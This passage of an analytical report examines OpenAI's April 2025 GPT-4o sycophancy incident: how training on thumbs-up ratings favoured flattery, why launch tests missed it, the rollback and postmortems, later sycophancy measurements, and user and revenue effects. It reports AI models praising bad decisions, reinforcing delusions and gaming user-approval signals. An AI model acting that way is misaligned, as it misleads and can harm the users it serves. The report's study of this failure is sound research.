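The Meta experiment supports part of OpenAI's explanation by showing that a modest weight on user approval can change a chatbot's tone and lower its helpfulness score while users respond more warmly. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show that the same weight produces it. Hearts also differ from thumbs because a user can't send a negative heart. And Meta trained on each signal with its own set of prompts, whereas the worked example averages the scores for a single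 answer.

Meta also had a good reason to want the signal, because user ratings contain information about whether a product is any good. In its data, people who gave more hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, and people who gave more thumbs-down were less likely to be.

### Bad balance or a bad question?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed the flattery in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*, a 2025 episode of the OpenAI Podcast. He said that training a model to earn more thumbs-up can make it sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly." If he's right, a developer can keep using thumbs-up ratings but give them less weight.

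*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of additional preference data would solve the problem. When people choose the better of two answers, that single choice reflects everything they value. Answers that seem better often also agree with the user, so a model trained on those choices learns to agree too. More ratings would have the same flaw, because the question raters answer doesn't separate "better" from "more agreeable."

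Measurements by Shapira and colleagues suggest that this argument holds for only a minority of prompts. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user say they think the answer is X but aren't sure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

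The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from a larger pool made the winning answer more sycophantic when the scores favored agreement and less sycophantic when they favored correction. Optimizing for human preferences can therefore improve candor or damage it, depending on what people reward for that kind of prompt.

The bias may be worse in ChatGPT than in these tests. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to reward agreement with it. Users who press the thumbs-up button are rating their own conversations, unlike paid annotators, who rate other people's. If the conjecture is correct, thumbs data will carry more of this bias than annotators' ratings, even when both are given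 the same weight.

They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, the flattering answer ended up a quarter of a point ahead, so a quarter-point penalty would be the smallest that stops training from increasing the flattery, and the rate would return to the original 30 percent. But a developer needs a reliable way to detect sycophantic answers to apply the penalty, and OpenAI's launch process didn't test for them.

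### Four kinds of check

OpenAI described four kinds of checks that a model goes through before launch. The first kind, which it calls offline evaluations, consists of automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April update generally did well on these, including on the tests of behavior.

None of the tests OpenAI used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a sycophancy test was in development. Some experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't already have one, since Anthropic had built its own in 2022.

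Researchers commonly use a simple test for sycophancy. They ask a model a question in neutral terms, ask it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. This would have shown whether the April update made GPT-4o agree with more of users' errors. It might have missed the extravagant praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement can vary separately inside a model. OpenAI would have needed at least two tests to cover users' complaints that weekend.

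Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users seeking help to cause harm. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress over time, and it reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new features. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went on to user trials. These tests weren't mainly designed to find the danger in the April update, which was that it could harm users who asked for advice in good faith by praising their bad decisions.

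In the A/B test, OpenAI gave a few candidate versions to a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily when they used it. OpenAI confirmed in its postmortem that the people who tried the model seemed to like it, but didn't mention the return rate.

An A/B test measures averages, which can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a model is slightly more pleasant for almost everyone but dangerous for one user in a thousand. A trial with 10,000 users would include about ten of those at risk. Even if all ten disliked the model, their ratings would barely change the average, and any who welcomed its support for a bad decision would rate it highly. On the podcast, Mark Chen said that only a small fraction of ChatGPT's most active users had flagged the sycophancy and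 that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. A company relying on average ratings to reveal the problem would probably have missed it.

The spot check came closest to catching the sycophancy. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and reported that it felt off. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

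OpenAI's version of the warning is milder. The company wrote that some expert testers had found the model "slightly" off, that some were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't record it as a formal test result. OpenAI does acknowledge in its postmortem that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the Slack channel makes the decision to launch harder to excuse, because anyone who read it would have known what the testers meant by "off," though neither source establishes who read it.

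### Why OpenAI launched anyway

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether some testers' subjective objection was reason enough to hold back a model with good test scores and contented users. They released it, and the company later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that performance metrics had won out over vibes. Willison considered the decision to release the model the biggest mistake in the affair.

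The lack of a sycophancy test also weakened the spot check, because the Model Behavior team could describe what was wrong but had no score to compare with the A/B results. A measurement showing, for example, that HH endorsed twice as many bad ideas as the March version would have been much harder to dismiss than a feeling. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI also didn't treat a personality problem as a reason to stop a launch, a policy it promised to change.

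The A/B test measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded, so it gave OpenAI little independent evidence. Engineers had trained HH partly on what users liked, then asked users whether they liked it. If people reward flattery in their ratings, a flattering model will score well in both training and testing, and the test will appear to confirm the training. Choosing among candidate models added pressure in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues showed that picking the highest-scoring of several answers increases sycophancy wherever sycophantic answers dominate the top scores. OpenAI picked among whole models instead of answers, but the same logic applies if the most flattering candidate was also the most popular.

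The company also had a commercial reason to trust the numbers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had pushed to measure usage better in early 2023, when many researchers saw little point in it. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of the product team's success, and HH raised it.

Turley has defended that measure. On the podcast he said that OpenAI doesn't try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT, and that a user who comes back after three months has found something valuable. His argument makes some sense, because a person who finishes a task quickly may spend less time in ChatGPT but return more often. But a trial before launch is a poor guide to what people will want in three months, and users might return daily for flattery as readily as for help. In its first postmortem, OpenAI conceded that it hadn't fully accounted for how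 people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

None of this proves that OpenAI set out to flatter people so that they would use ChatGPT more. Its managers may have read the return rate as evidence of quality, which is how Turley describes it. But Schechner and colleagues report that some staff had warned before April about overusing these signals, which makes ignorance a weaker defense. The managers who approved HH may still not have connected that risk to what the testers were telling them.

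Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued that the episode was far more than a problem of training methods. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, also looked at the company. It cited the loss of safety researchers over the previous year and a reported cut in the time and resources for safety testing, made two weeks before the update. Those cuts may have slowed work on a sycophancy test, but the brief offers no evidence that they affected HH. The remaining testers did notice a problem, and more testers would have made little difference if managers had still prioritized the A/B results.

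### What outsiders can confirm

The evidence about testing is stronger than the evidence about training. OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy and had overruled its own testers, though it had little to gain by doing so. Current and former employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a matching account, some anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

OpenAI hasn't published how many people took part in the A/B test, how long it lasted or how much more often they returned. The employees' description would fit an increase in daily return of either 0.1 percent or 10 percent. OpenAI would have had a strong temptation to launch if the increase was 10 percent, but the decision would look careless if it was only 0.1 percent.

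OpenAI called its explanation of what went wrong in training an early assessment and attributed the problem to several changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite conclusion by OpenAI teams, who examined what went into HH and decided they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. All three accounts point to the same cause, but they all depend on people inside OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a reproduction of the result by an outside laboratory would be.

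OpenAI could probably have run an ablation before it published the second postmortem on Friday, four days after the rollback began. Han and colleagues needed one or two days on 256 processors for each round of reinforcement learning on a large Llama model, though GPT-4o may have taken longer to train. OpenAI hasn't said what comparisons it made. The Georgetown brief noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. Its open questions included who had authorized the release and what scores the update had needed to pass.

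Retraining HH without the thumbs signal and running the original HH with memory switched off would resolve much of the uncertainty about the cause. Both experiments require the model's weights or training data, which OpenAI has never released.

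## Did the rollback and the explanations repair the damage?

OpenAI's second postmortem won over several critics who had been unimpressed by the first. The rollback only partly fixed ChatGPT, because the version it restored was also sycophantic.

### A thin apology, then an admission

In its first postmortem, OpenAI said a mistake of emphasis had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous." The company listed planned improvements but didn't explain how the update had passed its tests or disclose that some of its testers had doubts.

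Willison called this account "relatively thin." He thought it more notable that OpenAI had posted about its chatbot's personality on its news site at all. A user on OpenAI's forum was more critical, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the explanation "sidesteps the core concern" of absurd and unearned praise. The user also asked when people would be able to see how the model changed from day to day.

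OpenAI addressed many of these complaints in its second postmortem. It admitted that it had no test for sycophancy, that it had overruled its testers, and that its public release notes had included too little about the update.

Willison was delighted with the new post. He compared it to a good postmortem, the report a software company publishes after an outage, except that this one was about a personality bug. He thought OpenAI's most significant promise was that users would finally get proper release notes.

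### What former employees still doubted

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had been criticizing the company, was glad it had written the longer account. But he thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood every way it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's former interim chief executive, went further and urged the company to stop using signals from users in reinforcement learning. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on user ratings will do it by manipulating people, whereas cheating on a mathematics test does little harm.

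OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on user feedback. In the first postmortem it said it would revise how it used feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and in the second it described thumbs data as often useful. It offered to adjust the balance of its training signals, but Lowe and Shear objected to the use of one of those signals.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was more concerned with how the company checked its models. The day before the second postmortem, he told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly went against OpenAI's stated approach to model behavior. After reading the postmortem, he said he respected the company for admitting plainly that it had not tested for sycophancy, and that he hoped it would now test for every goal in its Model Spec.

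Six days later, he asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. He feared that preventing AI misbehavior might be much harder than the missing test made it look.

*Syco-bench*, an independent set of four tests, gives some support to that fear. The tests measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, shifts its position to match the user's, favors an idea because the user claims it, and plays along with delusions. Across the models tested, scores on the four tests were only weakly correlated. *Syco-bench* concludes that the tests either capture separate aspects of sycophancy or don't all measure it well. In either case, OpenAI could have run one reasonable test on the April update, seen a good result and still released a sycophantic model.

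### The model OpenAI put back

In both postmortems, OpenAI assured users that they now had an earlier version of GPT-4o with more balanced behavior. It was probably more balanced than the April update. But this was the March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the "sycophant-y" ones. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's decision not to restore an older model was defensible, since an older model would have been worse at homework and programming for millions of people who had noticed nothing wrong. But OpenAI was not fully candid about this choice. Neither postmortem mentioned that the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. Readers could have worked this out only by comparing Altman's Sunday post about "the last couple of" updates with the dates of those updates.

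OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the new model's tests, reports that the company also changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use. OpenAI acknowledged, as Parakhin had argued in April, that a prompt has less effect than further training. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, similarly thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

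GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback reached most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that throughout that spring and summer, ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people, who came back daily for many hours. The April update can't account for all of those conversations, because it was available for about five days.

### How sycophantic was it after the rollback?

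In the quickest outside check, CNN asked the restored ChatGPT only whether its reporter was a god. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered the same question more bluntly, "Nah, you're not a god."

A proper test of the rollback would have run the same several hundred prompts on the April and March versions. Outsiders had little chance to do this because the April version was gone by Tuesday night. The March version lasted longer and was also open to developers. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI announced on 27 March 2025 that developers could use the version then in ChatGPT as chatgpt-4o-latest. But that name doesn't identify a fixed version, so a researcher who used it in May and again in July might have tested two different models.

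The most detailed independent numbers come from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), for which a Princeton-led team tested GPT-4o several months after the rollback. The team had another AI model, Kimi K2, play a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose beliefs or pseudoscience. They used each of 14 opening prompts to start 20-turn conversations with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once on the ChatGPT site and once through the API, the connection that developers use, for a total of 56 conversations.

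Research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors: sycophancy, escalating the emotional tone, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice. They also graded four helpful behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

On the ChatGPT site, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials, then a fake internal response denying everything. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn and was more likely to flatter the simulated user than to push back.

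These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to provoke the behavior. Their human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o between April and the test. Even so, the results show that months after the rollback, GPT-4o would still readily encourage a user who seemed to be losing touch with reality.

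GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT site, where it referred the simulated user to help 40 times as often. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. For GPT-4o, those tests would have made ChatGPT look worse than it was.

### OpenAI's own sycophancy scores

OpenAI had promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and published the first results with GPT-5. It scored each model's answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and might provoke a bad response. It also measured sycophancy in a random sample of live answers from early A/B tests.

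| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's score on fixed messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophancy in live answers, free users | Baseline | 69% lower | Not reported |
| Sycophancy in live answers, paid users | Baseline | 75% lower | Not reported |

The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April update. If GPT-5 cut sycophancy in live answers by more than two thirds, the GPT-4o that users had after the rollback must still have produced a good deal of it by OpenAI's own measure.

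How much sycophancy remained is unclear, because OpenAI gave only the percentage reduction. A 69 percent fall would leave about one sycophantic answer in 32 if GPT-4o's starting rate had been one in ten, or about one in 3,200 if it had been one in a thousand. Even the lower rate could affect many people, because the product has hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This directly addressed the April failure by penalizing the behavior that thumbs-up ratings had encouraged, but it makes the test results less independent. If the company used the same scoring method in training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the method detected while keeping some that it missed. The results from Kirgis and colleagues are valuable here because people graded the answers. They found a threefold difference on the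 ChatGPT site, a reduction of about 67 percent. That is close to OpenAI's figures, although it covers four harmful behaviors in much more provocative conversations.

OpenAI then shifted its published tests toward mental health. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it introduced new evaluation sets and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut by 65 to 80 percent the responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's default in August 2026, no longer has a separate section on sycophancy. It instead covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users who press the model over a long conversation.

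These tests relate more closely to the most serious harms than a flattery score does. But they wouldn't catch a chatbot that calls a mediocre business plan brilliant, the kind of answer that made the April update notorious. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but without a published score, nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

### Can a behavior problem now stop a launch?

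OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps this promise, because a blocked release may never become public.

The August 2026 card describes a launch in which the evidence did conflict. In a deliberately difficult test using long conversations with simulated users, 96.7 percent of the previous default model's messages complied with OpenAI's policy on self-harm, compared with 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. The share of messages that broke the policy had therefore tripled. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline in compliance was statistically significant, but released the model because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable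 responses. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the test and the experiments disagreed.

The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI gave good results from live users more weight than a warning from another test. But its evidence was better in 2026, because it looked for the harmful responses themselves instead of relying on whether people liked the model and came back to it. It also published the bad result on the day of the launch. The decision shows that a significant decline on a self-harm test wasn't enough by itself to stop a release, though it doesn't prove that the company broke its promise.

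OpenAI has since withdrawn another update without waiting for a public outcry. Its *Model Release Notes* record that on 6 June 2025 it began rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. As in April, OpenAI caught the problem after release.

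The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley told employees in a message that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

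### Release notes and a choice of personalities

The Decoder reported that, before the rollback, OpenAI had said it wanted to explain how its models' behavior changed but could not yet do so. In its second postmortem, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI was open about limitations at first. When it upgraded ChatGPT's voice feature on 7 June 2025, it warned that audio quality might sometimes drop and that users might occasionally hear sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. Many later notes were shorter and described only improvements. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote a single sentence saying that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would improve the tone of follow-ups and reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and listed no limitations. The teasers recall the April 2025 update, which OpenAI's testers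 had found too eager to keep conversations going.

At least one change took 25 days to appear in the notes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced a third setting, Extended, so people who chose it got less thinking than they had asked for. The notes describe both changes in an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting.

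Good release notes also matter to researchers. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an automated test that one of them, Sam Paech, created. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. In October, the proportions were roughly reversed, though the model name was the same. OpenAI's notes list an update on 3 October to help GPT-5 Instant respond to people in distress, which may account for some of the change. But the note has no test scores, so a researcher couldn't have used it to predict such a large reversal.

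OpenAI delivered the choice of personalities it had promised in the first postmortem. By late 2025 users could pick styles such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly," and by January 2026 they could also adjust the chatbot's warmth and use of emoji. These settings help people who found the April update irritating, but they do less for people who mistake flattery for honest judgment, because those people have no reason to choose a more candid style.

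OpenAI also followed up on a vaguer promise to seek democratic feedback when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025, partly in response to public input. Its model release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 contain no mention of the opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates before launch. However, OpenAI had committed to this only "in some cases" and may have tested updates privately with small groups.

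### Did candor restore trust?

OpenAI's candor improved its standing among people who read technical explanations closely. Willison went from criticism to delight in two days, and Lowe and Adler both credited the company for its willingness to explain the failure, while continuing to disagree with it. Adler later expressed doubts about whether ChatGPT was fixed, so a better opinion of the company's honesty didn't give him confidence in its product.

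Whether the postmortems affected ordinary users is much less certain. Most people who use ChatGPT don't read OpenAI's blog, and the company published no measure of trust from before and after the posts. Many users probably judged the repair by whether the chatbot stopped flattering them, so the rollback would have mattered more to them than anything OpenAI wrote.

The explanations were least useful to people who had believed the flattery. Someone who had accepted ChatGPT's praise for stopping medication might never have learned that OpenAI considered such answers a defect. Neither postmortem mentioned any attempt to contact users whose doubts or anger ChatGPT had reinforced. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that their conversations might have raised safety concerns.

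OpenAI's candor also gave its critics stronger evidence. Georgetown Law used the company's own admissions to argue that OpenAI had neglected to test for sycophancy and had released the update despite known problems. The first postmortem, which Willison had found thin, contained neither admission.

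## Did customers leave ChatGPT, and did rivals gain?

ChatGPT's user totals kept rising after the April update, so new users outnumbered any who left. But OpenAI announced those totals months apart, so millions of users could have left without visibly changing them. Revenue estimates, app removals, Reddit posts and a later boycott give a better idea of how large the loss could have been.

### Three days of growth

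In early October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's first postmortem had put the number at 500 million. If both figures were accurate when OpenAI gave them, ChatGPT gained a net 300 million weekly users (arrivals minus departures) in about 160 days, or 1.9 million a day.

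| Share of users who leave | Number of people | Days of growth needed to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 2.7 |
| 5% | 25 million | 13 |
| 10% | 50 million | 27 |
| 20% | 100 million | 53 |

Rounding would also have hidden a loss of five million, because OpenAI's next total, in August, was simply 700 million.

The starting figure is also uncertain. OpenAI had already given 500 million as the total for the end of March. Measured from that date, growth averaged 1.6 million a day, and ChatGPT would have needed just over three days to replace five million people. Altman added to the uncertainty in mid-April, when he suggested in a TED interview that the user base had doubled in a few weeks. He also said that about 10 percent of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot," which Fortune (2025) converted to roughly 800 million people. That is 300 million more than the March figure, a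 difference 60 times as large as a loss of five million.

ChatGPT grew at about the same rate in the period that includes the April update as in the one that followed. It gained 200 million weekly users in the 18 weeks from the end of March to early August and another 100 million in the nine weeks to early October, or about 11 million a week in both periods. If tens of millions of people had left in late April, growth would probably have been slower in the first period than in the second. The user totals are too heavily rounded to rule out a smaller loss.

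A weekly user total also doesn't show whether people stayed but used ChatGPT less. A programmer who moved all serious work to a rival and kept ChatGPT for recipes would still count as a weekly user. In a 2025 working paper written with OpenAI's economics team, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they joined and found that use grew over time in every group. This is evidence against a lasting drop in use among established users, though long-run averages could easily miss a drop that lasted a week.

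### Money and deleted apps

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. With only one figure for each year, these estimates can't isolate the effect of the April update, but they indicate that only a large loss would have been visible outside OpenAI.

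Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In early 2026 it had about 50 million subscribers among some 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* If the proportion was similar in April 2025, a loss of five million users would have included about 280,000 subscribers, who would have paid $67 million a year at the standard price of $20 a month. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by an average of $38 million a day in 2025, so the company would have made up the loss in less than two days.

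Those who left might have included an unusually large share of subscribers, since paying users tend to use ChatGPT more and so had more chances to notice the flattery. Even if all five million were subscribers, OpenAI would have lost $1.2 billion a year, only about as much as its annualized revenue grew in an average month of 2025. Cancellations would also have taken time to affect revenue, because a subscriber who canceled on 27 April had already paid for the current month.

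Companies that depend on a model's judgment might be less forgiving than people who use it for fun. Fortune reported that OpenAI had passed two million paying business users in February 2025. Sacra estimates that by 2026, business customers were bringing in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Some firms may have left over the April update, but businesses as a whole went on to spend far more with OpenAI.

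App removals are a more direct sign of customers leaving. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* cites estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, that people uninstalled ChatGPT 132 percent more often in April 2026 than in April 2025, the month of the flattering update. Futurism treated this increase as a bad sign for OpenAI in 2026, but it also means that April 2025 had fewer than half as many uninstalls as April 2026.

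Part of that difference arose because ChatGPT had more users in 2026. Sensor Tower estimated that its monthly users had grown by 78 percent over the year. If both estimates cover the same countries, uninstalls per user were about 30 percent higher in April 2026 than in April 2025 (2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.30). People therefore don't appear to have abandoned ChatGPT at an exceptional rate in April 2025. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the update was available for only the last week of April 2025, and April 2026 was itself a bad month for OpenAI. The comparison also leaves out people who used ChatGPT only in a web browser.

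### What people wrote on Reddit

People can think worse of a company and remain its customers. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology tracked opinion in 668,063 posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities devoted to AI. They used an AI model to identify which chatbots each post mentioned and, if it mentioned only one, to label the writer's attitude as positive, neutral or negative.

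They checked the model's labels against the majority verdict of three human readers on 150 posts, and 82 percent matched. The model labeled about 51 of the posts negative, compared with the readers' 42, so its labels probably exaggerate how negative Reddit is. This matters less for comparisons between periods.

The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025. The neutral share fell from 45 to 33 percent, and the positive share hardly changed. The negative share rose by an average of about half a percentage point a month, and was well on its way up before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Posts about Google's models grew more negative at nearly the same pace. The April 2025 update can't explain a trend that began years earlier and also affected a competitor.

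Some of the growing criticism on Reddit may reflect a change in what people think is worth posting. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT community on Reddit. In January 2023, 61 percent of requests for help were for guidance or about how to use ChatGPT, and 17 percent were about something not working as expected. By November 2025, those figures were 26 and 32 percent. As ChatGPT became an ordinary product, people had less reason to write about it when it worked, so the community could become more critical even if its members used ChatGPT as much as ever.

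Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts from the 46 days before each new OpenAI model's release with posts from the 46 days after. They didn't treat the April update as an event, but GPT-4.1 and o3 came out in mid-April 2025. The periods after those releases run to about the end of May and cover the update, the rollback and both postmortems. The table gives the results for these and other 2025 releases. The researchers used longer periods for Anthropic (55 days) and Google (104 days).

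| Release | Month in 2025 | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | April | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | November | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | May | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Anthropic Claude 4.1 | August | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Anthropic Claude 4.5 | September | +4.0 | −7.7 |
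| Google Gemini 2.5 | March | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Google Gemini 3.0 | November | +3.5 | −1.9 |

Posts about OpenAI became slightly less negative in the six weeks that included the flattery scandal. Neither of the two April results suggests a lasting backlash, though they cover nearly the same period and so are almost the same measurement. The method can detect a backlash, since negative posts rose by more than 10 points after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o.

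The study could still have missed a short burst of anger. If the negative share had jumped by 20 points during the five days of the update, the average for the whole 46 days would have risen by only about two points, and a warm reception for the new models could have offset that. The researchers also excluded posts without text, and many of the complaints in April were screenshots. Each remaining post counted once, whether it had two upvotes or 26,000.

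Posts in the ChatGPT community show a similar pattern. Dai and colleagues found that 27.2 percent of posts in the week of GPT-5's launch made at least one of three common complaints about the change. Their tables show no comparable peak in complaints in April 2025. The share of posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT did peak that month, at 3.8 percent. Some of these posts may have been objections to the flattery, because "personality" and "tone" are among the words that distinguish them, and their writers complained of declining quality about twice as often as other people did. Dai and colleagues averaged their figures over 30 days and acknowledge that their method suits long-term changes better than brief surges.

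Reddit users were among the first to complain about the flattery. If their overall opinion of OpenAI didn't fall for long, the opinion of less attentive users probably didn't either, though people who never post could be an exception.

### The 2026 boycott

Ten months after the update, some users left ChatGPT in numbers outsiders could measure, but for a reason unrelated to flattery. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to work with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic had just refused such a deal. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) valued OpenAI's contract at $200 million and linked Claude's rise to a user boycott.

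That Saturday, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before, according to the Sensor Tower analysis *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). They averaged three times their earlier level through the following Tuesday. One-star reviews increased nearly ninefold on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store and held first place for at least four days.

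The drop in use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent on the Saturday but were down only 2 percent from the previous week, so part of the fall may have been an ordinary weekend dip. Lee also reports a 17 percent fall in US visits to the ChatGPT website, but based on the dates given, this compares a Sunday with a Monday, when more people are at work. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily mobile users rose 3 percent on Monday, 2 March.

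These figures are estimates, and tracking companies disagreed on when Claude's US downloads first exceeded ChatGPT's. Sensor Tower put it on the Monday. Appfigures put it on the Saturday, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. A third company, Similarweb, cautioned that the dispute over military work might not be the only reason for Claude's surge.

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. That count included people who only shared a message or registered on its website, as well as those who canceled subscriptions. Even if all of them had quit ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost one in 600 of its weekly users and at most about 3 percent of its paid subscribers.

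OpenAI kept growing during the boycott. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, the company reported that consumer use had spread across age groups and deepened in more countries that quarter. Sacra estimates that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion that quarter to $6.7 billion in the next. Uninstalls were still high in March, up 413 percent on a year earlier, according to The Verge. Annual growth in ChatGPT's monthly users slowed from 168 percent in January to 78 percent in April, though it would probably have slowed anyway because there were fewer new people left to reach.

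The longer-term loss is hard to separate from competition. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which tracks seven leading chatbot apps in the United States, put ChatGPT's share of daily users at 38.7 percent in March 2026, down from almost 52 percent six months earlier. The share fell in March for the fourth month in a row, so the decline started before the boycott. The whole market grew by 22 percent over those six months, so the number of daily US mobile users of ChatGPT fell by roughly 9 percent. Apptopia blames increased competition.

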